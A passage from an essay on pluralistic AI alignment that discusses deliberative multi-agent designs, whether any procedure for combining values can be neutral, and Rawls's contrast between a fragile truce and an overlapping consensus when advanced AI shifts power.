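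*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a design for such cases. AI agents representing people in different social roles would deliberate together, the system would record the source of each view it combined, and auditors could examine the whole process. Nobody has built it yet. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns against smoothing over real conflicts of value, and argues that giving varied answers is not enough to keep those conflicts visible. A system designed this way might produce fewer statements that everyone endorses than the Habermas Machine, but the losing side could see what it had given up.

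### Whether any procedure can be neutral

Each of these procedures rests on values that somebody rejects. Gabriel's three approaches start from the idea that people are free and equal, which someone who believes priests should rule would deny. One person, one vote gives no vote to animals or future generations. A bargain takes existing property rights as given. A model that presents a religion as one reasonable view among several contradicts believers who think it is the only truth. People could vote on which procedure to use, but they would need a procedure for that vote too, and Gabriel acknowledges the danger of an endless regress.

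He replies, drawing on Sen, that no perfect way of combining people's values will probably ever exist, so people should compare the imperfect ones and improve them. People who can't agree on the best voting system may still all prefer any of the usual ones to rule by a single company. They might also accept a procedure they don't consider neutral, because it gives them a better chance than a fight would.

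The argument for compromise is a good answer to people who would lose without an agreement, but it gives the strongest party little reason to take part. It also won't persuade people who think the likely result is an atrocity. Someone who believes that AI workers are slaves will not accept their slavery just because the vote was fair, any more than abolitionists accepted slavery in the nineteenth century.

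Agreements that each side accepts only because it fears the alternative can also collapse when power shifts. Rawls called such a truce a modus vivendi and thought it less stable than an overlapping consensus, in which people would keep to the terms even if they became strong enough to break them. Advanced AI could shift power very quickly, and unbreakable contracts would help a truce survive that. But such contracts would also preserve the starting shares and any moral mistakes the parties had made. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality because it may contain such mistakes. Setting a date for renegotiation would let the parties correct mistakes, but it would also let whoever had become stronger by then demand better terms.
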